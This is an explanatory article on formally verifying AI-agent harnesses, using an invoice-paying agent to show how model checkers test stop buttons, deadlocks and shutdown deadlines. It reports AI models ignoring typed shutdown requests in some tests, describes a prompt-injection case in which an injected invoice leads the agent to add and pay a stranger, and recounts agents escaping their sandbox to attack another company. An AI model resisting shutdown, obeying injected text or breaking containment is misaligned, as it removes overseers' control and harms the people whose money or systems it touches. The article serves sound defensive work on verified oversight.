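# Formal verification of safety properties in AI-agent software: what can be proved and what cannot

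## What does it mean to prove something about an AI agent's software?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have applied it for decades to communication protocols, telephone exchanges and operating-system kernels, where rare faults can have serious consequences and testing tends to miss them. In the last few years, researchers have also applied it to AI agents. An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions such as running a command or sending money. Because this software is a conventional program, it is possible in principle to prove, for example, that a stop command always gets through or that the agent cannot pay an unapproved supplier.

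### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls before then.

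Engineers call the conventional program that runs this loop the harness. It calls the language model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word in nearly the same sense, for the loop that calls Claude and routes its tool calls. It treats the log of events and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where generated code runs, as separate from the harness, so a theorem about the loop alone covers neither.

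A small company, for example, might use an agent to handle its bills. The agent's language model can request three tools. One reads the next message in a mailbox, one sends a reply, and one pays an invoice, given a payee, an account number and an amount. The harness holds a list of approved suppliers and blocks payments to anyone else. The bookkeeper has a stop button, which sets a flag that the harness reads before each tool call. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so a stranger may hide instructions in an invoice in the hope that the language model will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

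### What a proof adds to a test suite

The company's developers could send the agent a thousand sample messages and check what it pays. Each test examines one run. A proof concerns all of them, in a sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that finishes simply repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A program has the property when every run it can produce lies in that set:

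runs(program) ⊆ property

A proof must be finite, even though the program may have infinitely many runs. For many properties, an invariant makes this possible. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that an invariant is a statement that induction shows to hold in every state the system can reach. An example is "every payment so far went to an approved supplier". It holds at the start because the agent has paid nobody. Reading a message or sending a reply does not change the payments made so far. The payment step checks that the payee is on the approved list before it sends money, so if the statement held before the step, it holds afterward. Since no step can make the statement false, it holds throughout every run, however long.

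The induction would fail, though, if the bookkeeper could remove suppliers from the list. If she removed a supplier today who was paid last week, the statement would become false, even though nothing improper had happened. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck at the removal step and have to change the statement to say "approved at the time of payment". Much of the practical value of verification comes from forcing people to make such corrections.

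Running more tests cannot replace a proof. A lemma in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) shows that, for properties of runs over time, finite tests from the outside can confirm only trivial ones and can refute exactly those that forbid something. A proof applies to a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system's states and steps that is simpler than the system itself, or to source code whose meaning the verifier defines mathematically. Only a test exercises the real mail server and the real bank interface, so the developers of the invoice agent would want tests as well as proofs.

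### Safety and liveness

Verification specialists sort properties into two classes. A safety property claims that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing to be irremediable, meaning that any run that violates the property does so within some finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A liveness property claims that something good eventually happens, with no limit on how long it takes. No finite observation can refute this claim, because the good thing could still happen later. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the same two definitions four decades later. "Safety" in this sense is a logical category that need not involve harm, so "the agent never sends a reply in French" is also a safety property.

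Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, expresses both classes compactly. In the syntax of the verification tool SPIN, `[]` stands for "always" and `<>` for "eventually". A safety property of the invoice agent is

`[] (pay -> approved)`

which reads: at every moment of every run, if the harness makes a payment, then the payee is on the approved list. A liveness property is

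`[] (stop -> <> halted)`

which reads: at every moment of every run, if the bookkeeper has pressed stop, then at that moment or some later one the agent has halted. An agent that halts nine years after the button press satisfies this formula. If the company wants a halt within five steps, the claim changes class, because a run of five steps without a halt refutes it, and it becomes a safety property.

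Proving a safety property requires an invariant, while proving a liveness property requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument. The prover finds a quantity, such as the number of tool calls still in a queue, that shrinks as the run proceeds and cannot shrink forever. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so together these two techniques cover every property.

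Researchers have begun to write such formulas for agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists thirty for systems in which one host agent delegates work to other agents and tools. One of them, a liveness property, requires that every user request eventually receives a response. Another, a safety property, forbids the host agent from invoking an outside tool that has not passed validation. The paper presents the formulas as requirements for designers and does not check them against any harness's code.

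### How the tools work

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, lists SPIN, NuSMV, Dafny and Coq among the established verification tools. These tools differ in what the user must supply and in what a favourable result means.

A model checker searches the states of a formal model for a violation of a property. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes how the best-known one works. The user describes each process in a small language called Promela. For the invoice agent, the processes might be the harness, the language model and the bookkeeper. SPIN turns each process into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, and combines the automata to cover every possible order of steps. It also builds an automaton for the behaviour that the user claims is impossible, and searches for a run of the combined system that shows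 that behaviour. If the claim is that no payment follows a stop command, SPIN would find the run in which the harness reads the flag and finds it clear, the bookkeeper presses the button, and the harness then sends the money. SPIN writes this counterexample to a file that the user can replay step by step. For a liveness property, the counterexample is a loop, a run that keeps returning to the same states without the good thing ever happening.

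This works only because everything in the description is finite, including the range of each variable and the capacity of each message channel. Even so, Holzmann warns that the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of processes. A search may also stop early. According to *Spin Verifier's Roadmap*, the tool's own guide, SPIN cuts off runs at about 10,000 steps unless the user raises the limit, and a search that reaches the limit is incomplete. A result of "no errors found" is therefore much weaker after a truncated search than after an exhaustive one. TLC, which checks descriptions in the language TLA+, also lists states one by one. NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, represents whole sets of states by formulas and computes the successors of a set in one operation, so it can handle some systems with far too many states to list.

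Proof assistants such as Coq (now Rocq), Isabelle and Lean do not have the finite limit. The user defines the system, states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel rejects the proof, the user sees the failing step and the goal that remains open. The check is the same whether a person or a program wrote the proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a language model wrote the Coq proofs, with up to thirty attempts at each lemma, and the kernel accepted a proof of every lemma the researchers had targeted. Automating proofs this way reduces the labour that used to keep proof assistants out of most projects, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

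Dafny, a deductive verifier, is closer to everyday programming. The programmer annotates code with contracts, for example that the payment routine contacts the bank only if the payee is on the list. Dafny turns each contract into a logical formula, and an automatic solver searches for values that would break the contract. *Schwarz* (2026) pairs such a solver with a proof-writing agent. In that system, "unsat" certifies that no violating case exists, while a supposed violation counts only once a replay on the concrete program confirms it. A timeout or an "unknown" is inconclusive, and the agent then tries to repair the proof. A failed Dafny run can therefore mean that the program is wrong or merely that the solver needs more help.

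Bounded checkers such as Kani, for the language Rust, work on source code and need fewer annotations. They translate all paths through the program, up to a fixed number of loop iterations, into one formula for a solver. An example in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) shows the sizes involved. Ten permitted kinds of action, plus one symbol for everything else, give 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight requests. Bounded checks can raise false alarms about liveness. A run that ends just after the bookkeeper presses stop looks like a failure to halt, although the halt might come one step later. *Bounded Model Checking of Temporal Formulas with Alloy* (2012) describes such false alarms and the usual remedy, which is to accept a counterexample only if it loops back to an earlier state.

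Information-flow analysis tracks data instead of states. For example, the analyst labels incoming mail as untrusted, and the tool traces that label through assignments and branches and reports any path by which an untrusted value reaches the account-number field of a payment. The strongest guarantee of this kind, noninterference, means that changing the protected inputs cannot change what a given observer sees. Many such tools use abstract interpretation, which Metere explains as running the program on summaries of values, such as an interval in place of an integer or a pattern in place of a network address. The summaries cover every real value and some impossible ones, so the tool may raise false alarms. A result with no alarms is reliable, provided that the analyser handles the programming language correctly.

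| Family | Takes in | Returns | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-state model checker (SPIN, TLC) | Finite formal model, temporal formula | A completed search, or a run that breaks the formula | The code itself; states beyond memory or depth limits |
| Symbolic model checker (NuSMV) | Finite formal model, temporal formula | Confirmation, or a run that breaks the formula | The code itself; systems with no compact encoding |
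| Proof assistant (Rocq, Isabelle, Lean) | Definitions, theorem, proof | Acceptance, or the failing step and open goal | Whatever the definitions omit |
| Deductive verifier (Dafny) | Code with contracts | Proof of each contract, a failure or a timeout | Outside code that the contracts only describe |
| Bounded code checker (Kani) | Code, assertions, a bound | No violation within the bound, or a failing case | Runs beyond the bound |
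| Information-flow analysis | Code, labels on data | Forbidden flows, or none | Whether permitted data is true; often timing |

### The language model as an arbitrary source of outputs

None of these tools can analyse the language model itself. Metere points out that an analyser can determine everything a script might do from its source, but a language model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and random choices during generation, and program analysis reveals nothing useful about these. *BEAVER* (2025) acknowledges that rigorous verification of language models is generally considered infeasible at their scale, but offers a weaker guarantee by computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt satisfies a given property. These bounds apply to a fixed prompt, whereas the invoice agent faces prompts that strangers write after the analysis is over.

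The usual solution is to assume nothing about the language model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses this approach to verify a small harness called PocketFlow. It represents the language model as a Dafny procedure with a declared result type but no body, so the proof must hold for every action of that type. For the invoice agent, this means every payee, account number and amount that could appear in a payment request. The theorem holds whether the language model is competent, confused or controlled by a malicious invoice, and it still holds if a more capable model is substituted. Moon and Varshney call such a guarantee universal and rank it above distributional guarantees, which hold for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and empirical ones, which cover only the inputs someone tried.

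Treating the language model as an arbitrary source of actions means that no theorem can rely on it to act sensibly. "Every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" is unprovable, because an arbitrary source may never request a payment. The liveness property of Allegrini and colleagues, that every request eventually gets a response, also fails in a plain version of the loop that Bolin describes, because an arbitrary source may keep requesting tool calls forever. Only a limit in the harness on the number of rounds restores the property. The approved list also doesn't stop an arbitrary source from paying a legitimate supplier twice. Finally, these proofs assume that every call to the language model returns, so they don't cover a call that hangs. That could be the most important case for a stop button that takes effect only between calls.

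### Three questions to put to any result

If the company's software vendor announces that it has formally verified the invoice agent, the first question is what it verified. It may have verified a one-page Promela model of the harness, Dafny source that a compiler turns into the running program, or the Rust code in use. The same formula can hold in all three cases, but they differ greatly in how closely they match the software that moves the money.

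What the vendor's formula, `[] (pay -> approved)`, guarantees depends on what "approved" means. If it means "on the list", and the agent also has a tool that adds suppliers to the list, a stranger's invoice can lead the language model to add the stranger and then pay him. Every run, including this one, satisfies the formula. Moon and Varshney list a policy that fails to capture the intended one as a way a verified system can still fail, and the verifier gives no warning of it.

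Finally, a proof depends on what the vendor assumed. Verification specialists use the term "trusted base" for everything that a proof does not cover but that must be right for the proof to hold in practice. The trusted base that Moon and Varshney list includes the written policy, the mapping between the formal model and real events, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the small piece of code that converts the language model's output into a typed action. They treat the language model as arbitrary so that the list does not have to include the model, its training or its prompts.

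Effect exclusivity is the assumption that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. It deserves particular suspicion because real harnesses do not satisfy it automatically. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other servers must enforce their own guardrails. If the company later gives its agent a general-purpose shell that has network access and can read the bank credentials, the language model can request a command that contacts the bank directly. The theorem about the payment tool would still be true, but it would not protect against that transfer.

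## Can a model checker show that a stop command is never blocked?

The bookkeeper can stop the invoice agent by typing "stop now" into the conversation, which relies on the language model to end the task, or by pressing a button that makes the harness end it. A model checker might be able to prove that a stop command is never blocked, but only for the button.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models comply with typed shutdown requests. The researchers inserted these requests into recorded agent conversations, gave each of seven models a way to check the operator's signature, and ran 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests built on programming tasks, 3.6% of those built on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those built on real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate for any one model was 11.7%. In a smaller experiment without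 the signature check, the researchers hid a stop request in files that the agent read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A stranger who can write to the mailbox might therefore be able to stop the invoice agent too.

Figures like these can help a company choose a language model, but they cannot prove that the model will always stop when asked. A formal model that treats the language model as an arbitrary source of outputs includes runs in which it ignores every request to stop, and a model checker would immediately return one of them. The button avoids this problem because it depends only on ordinary code.

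Ordinary code can still mishandle a stop command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists thirty decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, each with a rule to test. The core rule for stopping is that no new tool call or request to the language model starts after a stop. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed the test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping. Such tests cover only the orders of events that somebody scripted. A stop can arrive between any two steps of any process, and a model checker tries all of those points.

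### A stop message stuck in the queue

In the simplest design, the button sets a flag, and setting a flag cannot block. But if the button and the agent loop run in separate processes, the stop command usually travels as a message. Suppose the vendor gives the loop a single inbox for everything it receives, with room for one message. The Promela program below shows what can then go wrong. The results for it and its later versions come from working through the states by hand, not from a published experiment.

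```
mtype = { request, reply, stop };
chan jobs  = [1] of { mtype };
chan inbox = [1] of { mtype };
bool pressed, halted;

active proctype Worker() {
  do
  :: inbox ? stop -> halted = true; break
  :: jobs ! request -> inbox ? reply
  od
}
active proctype Tool() {
end: do
  :: jobs ? request -> inbox ! reply
  od
}
active proctype Bookkeeper() {
  pressed = true; inbox ! stop
}
```

An exclamation mark sends a message and a question mark receives one. Each `::` opens an option in a loop. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) explains that an option is eligible only when its first statement can execute, and that SPIN explores every eligible option. The statement `inbox ? reply` can execute only if a reply is at the front of the inbox. The label `end` marks a place where a process may remain forever without this counting as an error.

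The worker represents the agent loop. The program omits the content of the language model's requests because it doesn't affect whether a message gets through. The program also lets the worker make requests forever, which is the hardest case for a stop command.

The fault appears in this run:

1. The worker sends a request to the tool and waits for a reply.
2. The tool takes the request and pays the invoice.
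3. The bookkeeper presses stop, and the stop message fills the inbox.
4. The tool tries to report the payment but cannot, because the inbox is full.
5. The worker needs a reply, finds the stop message at the front of the inbox and cannot take it.

No process can now take a step. This is a deadlock, which SPIN reports as an "invalid end state" without a formula from the user. The agent has stopped, but not because of the stop command. The variable `halted` is still false, and shutdown code, such as the code that closes the bank session, never runs. The report of the payment never reaches the log either, so a bookkeeper who restarts the agent may pay the same invoice twice.

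From outside, the deadlocked agent looks like one that has obeyed the stop command. A safety formula forbidding further payments would not expose the fault in this state, because the agent makes no further payments. An ordinary test could also easily miss it, because the worker halts correctly whenever it takes the stop message before sending another request.

A larger inbox does not help. If it has room for two messages, the tool can deliver its reply, but the reply is queued behind the stop message. The worker checks only the front of the queue, so it keeps waiting.

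### A separate channel, and a worker that never reads it

The obvious repair is to give the stop command its own channel. The bookkeeper's process now executes `stops ! stop`, and the worker waits on both channels at once:

```
chan stops = [1] of { mtype };

active proctype Worker() {
  jobs ! request;
  do
  :: inbox ? reply -> jobs ! request
  :: stops ? stop -> halted = true; break
  od
}
```

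This version has no deadlock. Only one request is ever outstanding, so the tool always finds room for its reply, and a waiting worker can take the stop message as soon as it arrives. The vendor can now ask SPIN to check that every stop request is eventually followed by a halt:

`ltl { [] (pressed -> <> halted) }`

The formula fails. SPIN can find a run in which the worker alternates forever between taking a reply and sending a request, while the stop message sits unread in its channel. Each time the worker returns to the top of the loop with a reply waiting, it can take either the reply or the stop message, and nothing in the program makes it choose the stop message.

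SPIN's fairness setting removes some unrealistic counterexamples, but not the worker's loop. It restricts the search to runs in which any process that remains able to take a step eventually takes one. This excludes, for instance, a run in which the bookkeeper's process sets `pressed` and then never gets the processor time to send its message. The worker's loop is still allowed because the worker takes steps all the time, and the setting does not control which of its open options a process picks.

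A stronger assumption would make the formula true, namely that the worker eventually picks any option that keeps becoming available. The vendor would then have to show that the programming library that chooses between waiting messages really behaves this way. It is easier to change the worker so that it checks the stop channel before every new request:

```
  do
  :: stops ? stop -> halted = true; break
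  :: inbox ? reply ->
       if
       :: stops ? stop -> halted = true; break
       :: empty(stops) -> jobs ! request
       fi
  od
```

At the inner choice, the worker must now take the stop whenever the stop channel holds a message, because `empty(stops)` is then false. Once the message is in the channel, the worker can send at most one more request, and only if it found the channel empty just before the message arrived. It then returns to the top of the loop, where it either takes the stop directly or takes a reply and then must take the stop. The formula therefore holds, assuming the ordinary fairness between processes that ensures the bookkeeper sends its message.

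The first option in the loop matters when a tool fails. If the tool crashes after taking a request, it never replies, and a worker that checked for stops only after replies would wait forever. The user can test this by adding a line that lets the tool quit after taking a request. *RECEIPT* (2026) applies the same idea to the protocol between an agent and the programs it runs in a terminal. Its formal model, written in TLA+, lets the program exit between any two steps. The protocol violated five of the seven properties without the paper's rules and none with them. The researchers also confirmed that an interruption could still take place under the rules. This check is useful because a protocol in which nothing happens satisfies most safety properties.

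In NuSMV the user describes how variables change from one state to the next, so a much smaller description is enough to show the problem with the free choice:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  pressed : boolean;
  halted  : boolean;
  pick    : {stops, inbox};
ASSIGN
  init(pressed) := FALSE;
  init(halted)  := FALSE;
  next(pressed) := case pressed : TRUE;
                        TRUE : {TRUE, FALSE}; esac;
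  next(halted)  := case pressed & pick = stops : TRUE;
                        TRUE : halted; esac;
LTLSPEC G (pressed -> F halted)
```

`G` and `F` correspond to SPIN's `[]` and `<>`. The specification fails because nothing assigns a value to `pick`, so NuSMV considers every sequence of choices, including the one where `pick` is always `inbox`. Deleting `& pick = stops` gives the stop command priority and makes the specification hold. Adding `FAIRNESS pick = stops` would also make it hold, because NuSMV would then consider only runs in which the worker picks the stop channel infinitely often. That line assumes what the company wants to find out, so anyone who reads a successful result should look for such lines first.

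Even the successful version promises only that a halt comes eventually; how long it takes is a separate problem.

### What researchers have checked in agents

The thirty temporal properties that Allegrini and colleagues propose include several about cancellation. A user or an outside agent may cancel a sub-task at various points in its life, and a cancelled sub-task must stay cancelled. Another property requires every sub-task to end as completed, cancelled or in error. None of the thirty says that a request to cancel takes effect. A sub-task that ignores the request and runs to completion satisfies them all. The missing property might be written like this, in the branching-time notation that the paper uses, where `AG` means "in every reachable state" and `AF` means "eventually, on every path":

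`AG (cancel_requested -> AF state = CANCELED)`

A designer would probably loosen this to allow for a sub-task that finishes just as the request arrives.

The properties also conflict with cancellation. One requires a sub-task in the "dispatching" state, on its way to an outside agent, to eventually reach "in progress". Another requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled, so a sub-task that a user cancels while it is dispatching can never reach "in progress". A system can therefore satisfy both properties only if it prevents users from cancelling sub-tasks at that stage. A model checker would quickly expose the conflict if the formal model allowed a user to cancel there. Allegrini and colleagues do not report running a model checker, and they leave extracting formal models from code to future work.

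*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically extracts formal models from the workflow graphs of agents built in four frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. Among other things, the tool checks that every step the agent can reach has some path to an exit. In one example, a developer has added a drafting step to an agent that sorts e-mail and forgotten to connect it to the sending step. Ordinary-priority mail then stops silently at the draft, and the tool prints the path that leads there. The checks take less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. The researchers found defects such as dead ends in 27% of 18 test workflows, but they warn against reading the figure as a rate for real products because they built those workflows themselves.

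A path to an exit does not guarantee that the worker will halt. The two-channel worker without priority passes this kind of check because some sequence of choices leads to a halt from each of its states, but it also has a run that never halts. In branching-time notation, the graph check corresponds to `AG EF halted`, where `EF` means that some path leads to a halt. The bookkeeper needs `AG (pressed -> AF halted)`, which requires every path after a press to lead to a halt.

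*AgentVerify* (2026) offers 23 templates for temporal formulas about an agent's memory, tool calls and interactions with people. It treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, which would let a model checker search all runs. In the reported evaluation, however, the researchers ran an agent on 15 scenarios, recorded the events and checked the formulas against the recordings. These checks don't show whether the formulas hold in other runs, and no finite recording can refute a liveness formula.

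The method was 86.67% accurate, against 80% for the best alternative, a difference of one scenario in fifteen. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues place it among twelve studies at high risk of bias, a group they associate with limited evaluations and unquantified claims of effectiveness. The study offers little evidence about whether stop commands are blocked.

The most thorough use of model checking here is *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies several agents that work at the same time and share resources. A language model writes a coordination protocol, and the model checker TLC searches it for deadlocks and other faults. When TLC finds one, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the protocol. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed at the first attempt and the rest within four repairs.

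Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts, and two patterns were the most common. In seven cases, an agent committed to receiving from one channel before knowing which channel would have a message, much as the worker in the shared-inbox program commits to a reply. In six others, a coordinating agent finished while another agent still needed it. Xia and colleagues describe a reviewer that finishes after three approvals, although the developers may have to come back. The repaired reviewer waits until each developer has signalled that the work is done.

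Once a protocol passes, the system copies it into the agents' prompts, and a monitor rejects any message or lock that the protocol does not declare. The monitor does not check the order of the steps, so an agent can still depart from the sequence that TLC verified. In the main comparison, 8.8% of monitored runs ended in deadlock or in livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress, compared with 21.1% of runs with prompts alone. In a separate experiment on 15 tasks that kept the monitor and varied only the protocol, verified protocols reduced these failures from 31.1% to 14.1%. Model checking evidently helped, but the properties proved for the protocol did not always hold for agents that followed it only because a prompt told them to.

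A stricter system, in which a mediator performed every lock and message operation for the agents, reduced deadlock and livelock to 4.5%. But it completed all objectives in only 44.7% of runs, compared with 81.5% with the monitor, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Strict enforcement suits a stop command better than a whole working protocol, because a stop command involves few steps and the agent does not need to improvise them.

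Xia and colleagues check for deadlock but not for liveness, because some endless loops are legitimate, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft, and requiring every protocol to terminate would exclude them. This reasoning is sound for ordinary work but does not apply to stop commands. The formula `[] (pressed -> <> halted)` allows the invoice agent to run indefinitely if nobody presses the button, and requires a halt only after someone does. Without such a check, a protocol like the two-channel worker would pass.

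### How much of the system a search covers

The growth in combined states that Holzmann warns about is usually called state explosion. The shared-inbox program has fewer than thirty reachable states. But suppose a larger harness has ten channels, each holding up to three messages, and each message is one of three kinds. Each channel then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible contents, so the ten channels together have 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, combinations, before counting the states of the processes themselves.

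Model checking is feasible because most of these combinations are usually unreachable. The protocols that Xia and colleagues checked had between 30 and 7.7 million distinct states, and TLC finished each in under a minute. The largest had seven agents, six locks and 17 channels. These results are encouraging for the invoice agent, whose stop path is far simpler. But five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that ran out of time. To make those searches finish, the system allowed fewer messages in a queue or simplified how agents retry after a failure. In some cases the simplified protocol left out behaviour that the task needed, so TLC did not verify everything the agents had to do.

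Whether a stop command can be blocked depends partly on what happens when a queue is full. By default, a SPIN process that sends to a full channel waits. A real message service may instead hold thousands of messages, discard new ones or return an error. A formal model in which senders wait does not cover a service that discards a stop command because its queue is full. Xia and colleagues allow three messages per channel by default and have TLC report any run that would exceed the limit as a violation. This is safer than silently cutting those runs off, because a successful check also shows that no run of the formal model exceeds the limit.

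The Promela program includes only one worker and a bookkeeper who presses the button once. If she presses it again while the worker is busy, the stop channel is already full and her own process has to wait, which could freeze the window that contains the button. If the agent starts a helper agent, the formula doesn't cover whether the helper halts too. Each of these cases requires an addition to the formal model, which enlarges the search. A successful check with two helpers does not by itself prove that the property holds with twenty.

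### Payments that arrive after the halt

The version of the worker that checks first for stops satisfies its liveness formula, but it still has a defect, because the tool can pay an invoice after the worker has halted. The worker can send a payment request and then take the stop message before the tool has picked up the request. The worker then halts, setting `halted` to true, and the tool takes the request from its channel and acts on it.

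This happens in real software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, using small programs with no language model. In cancelled runs, a tool could still take effect after the caller had been told that the run was over. In all five frameworks that can hold an action for approval, a second action from the same step could go ahead while the first was waiting. If the invoice agent requested two payments together and only one needed approval, the other could leave the bank while the bookkeeper was still deciding.

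The vendor could make the worker wait for any outstanding tool call to finish before it declares a halt. No payment would then follow the halt, but if a tool hung, the worker might never halt. Khan avoids this by putting a gate between the agent and the outside world. Every side effect must pass through the gate, which blocks any that arrive from a run after it has been cancelled. The worker can therefore halt at once, even if an outstanding tool call later requests a payment.

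Khan verified the core of this gate with several verification tools, including a TLC search of up to 75 million states. The proofs cover a formal model of the gate, which only testing connects to the running code. They also assume what Khan calls complete mediation, the gate's version of effect exclusivity, so they don't cover a tool with its own route to the bank. Within those limits, this is the closest published work to a verified stop for agents. But Khan deliberately limits the guarantee to safety, meaning that once the caller has observed the stop, the run has no further effects. In the shared-inbox deadlock, the caller never observes a stop, so the guarantee holds but doesn't help the bookkeeper. She also needs the liveness property that her stop command leads to a halt.

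The agent must also be unable to disable its own stop path. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with a related rule that prevents a helper agent's language model from cancelling or changing certain conditions the harness monitors for the agent. However, those conditions are used to wake the agent, not to stop it.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no work that uses Coq, Isabelle, SPIN or NuSMV to verify a real agent's full shutdown path, from pressing the stop button to the agent halting. Such work may have been published elsewhere or kept inside companies.

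## Can anyone prove how long a shutdown takes?

A worker that checks for stop messages before every request will halt eventually, but a bookkeeper watching the wrong invoices go out needs to know whether that will take two seconds or two hours. Halting eventually is a liveness property, which sets no time limit. Adding a limit on steps, as in "halts within five steps", makes it a safety property, but steps can take very different amounts of time. One step of the invoice agent may read a flag in less than a microsecond, and the next may wait a minute for the language model to answer.

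A useful deadline is therefore stated in seconds, as in "the agent halts within 90 seconds of the stop command". Like the five-step limit, this is a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline disproves it. To prove it, the vendor needs a formal model that includes clocks.

### Adding clocks to the formal model

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks, which are real-valued variables that all advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to have reached a certain value and can reset a clock to zero. Each of the automaton's fixed states, called a location, can limit how long the automaton stays there. UPPAAL, a model checker from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, searches systems of such automata. A clock can take infinitely many values, so UPPAAL groups the values into zones, such as "x is at most 30 and exceeds t by less than 5", and finitely many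 zones are enough to cover every run.

For the invoice agent, the worker might have three locations. In `Asking` it waits up to 60 seconds for the language model, in `Acting` it waits up to 30 seconds for a tool, and in `Halted` it does nothing more. The harness reads the stop flag on the way from `Asking` to `Acting`. A clock called `x` starts from zero when the bookkeeper presses the button. The vendor can then put this query to UPPAAL:

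`A[] (pressed and not Worker.Halted) imply x <= 90`

The query checks that in every reachable state, if the bookkeeper has pressed stop and the worker has not halted, at most 90 seconds have passed since the press. Working through the states by hand shows that the query holds. In the slowest run, the bookkeeper presses stop just after the worker has read the flag. The tool then takes its full 30 seconds and the language model its full 60 before the worker reads the flag again. If the limit is 89 seconds instead of 90, the query fails, and this run is the counterexample. If the harness also reads the flag when a tool returns, the worst case falls to 60 seconds.

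The limits of 60 and 30 seconds are assumptions. The UPPAAL result depends on each wait ending in time, so it does not apply if the real harness sets no timeout on its calls to the language model. A missing transition is easier to overlook. If the worker has to leave a location by a certain time but the vendor has forgotten to draw the transition out of it, time in the formal model stops. No later state exists that could break the deadline, so the query holds even though the worker is stuck. A separate query for deadlocks catches this mistake.

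### Where the time goes

The 90 seconds start at the press, but the company loses money from the moment the agent first does something wrong. The whole interval has five parts:

| Part | In the invoice agent | What can bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a wrong payment | Regular checks bound the wait for the next look, but not whether anyone recognises the problem |
| Human decision | The bookkeeper decides to press stop | A timer that stops the agent unless she intervenes |
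| Delivery | The press reaches the harness | On one computer, the operating system's response time; over a network, nothing that depends on the message arriving |
| Halting the process | The loop reaches a point where it can stop | Timeouts on every call, and frequent checks of the flag |
| Effects under way | Tools still running, payments submitted | Timeouts for the company's own tools; for the bank, nothing the company controls |

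No analysis of software bounds the second part as long as the decision is left entirely to a person. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes a February 2026 escalator accident at a station near Boston. A man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The danger was in plain view, and nobody needed permission to press the button.

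People can also hesitate after an automatic alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its agents had first breached its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. The evaluations continued after both alerts, so a faster stop mechanism would not have shortened the delay.

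### How quickly an operating system can respond

Engineers have bounded delivery more rigorously than any other part of a shutdown, at least within a single computer. There, a button press can raise an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor break off its current work. Worst-case execution time analysis calculates a limit that the operating system's response time cannot exceed on given hardware, whatever path the code takes.

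*Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) applied this analysis to seL4, a small kernel whose code already had a machine-checked correctness proof. While seL4 runs, it checks for waiting interrupts only at chosen points. The invoice agent's harness checks its stop flag in the same way. In both cases, the delay depends mainly on the longest stretch of work between two checks.

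The researchers first extracted a graph of all the paths through the compiled kernel. They used the compiled program to avoid making assumptions about the compiler, according to *WCET* by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. They then calculated the longest time each block of instructions could take, using a formal model of the processor and its caches, and manually entered the maximum number of repetitions for each of 56 loops. A solver then searched for the path with the greatest total time, a problem with 2.3 million variables that took about four hours. The first answer was more than 20 milliseconds, but it was for a path the kernel can never take. The researchers ruled out such paths by hand until the slowest remaining one was feasible.

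On an 800 MHz ARM processor, the researchers calculated a guaranteed response time of 1.74 milliseconds if any program may run on the machine. If the designer controls all the software and excludes slow operations such as deleting objects, the limit is 492.1 microseconds. The calculated times were between 5 and 10 times those measured when the researchers ran the slowest paths on real hardware, largely because the analysis has to assume the worst about cache contents. The limits apply only with the processor's second-level cache and branch prediction switched off, since the analysis did not cover either.

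Early results of the analysis led the team to change the kernel. A shortcut in the scheduler could leave any number of waiting threads in a queue, and the kernel would have to step through all of them before it responded. The developers removed the shortcut and made long operations check for interrupts at more points. This is the same kind of repair as making the harness read its flag after every tool call.

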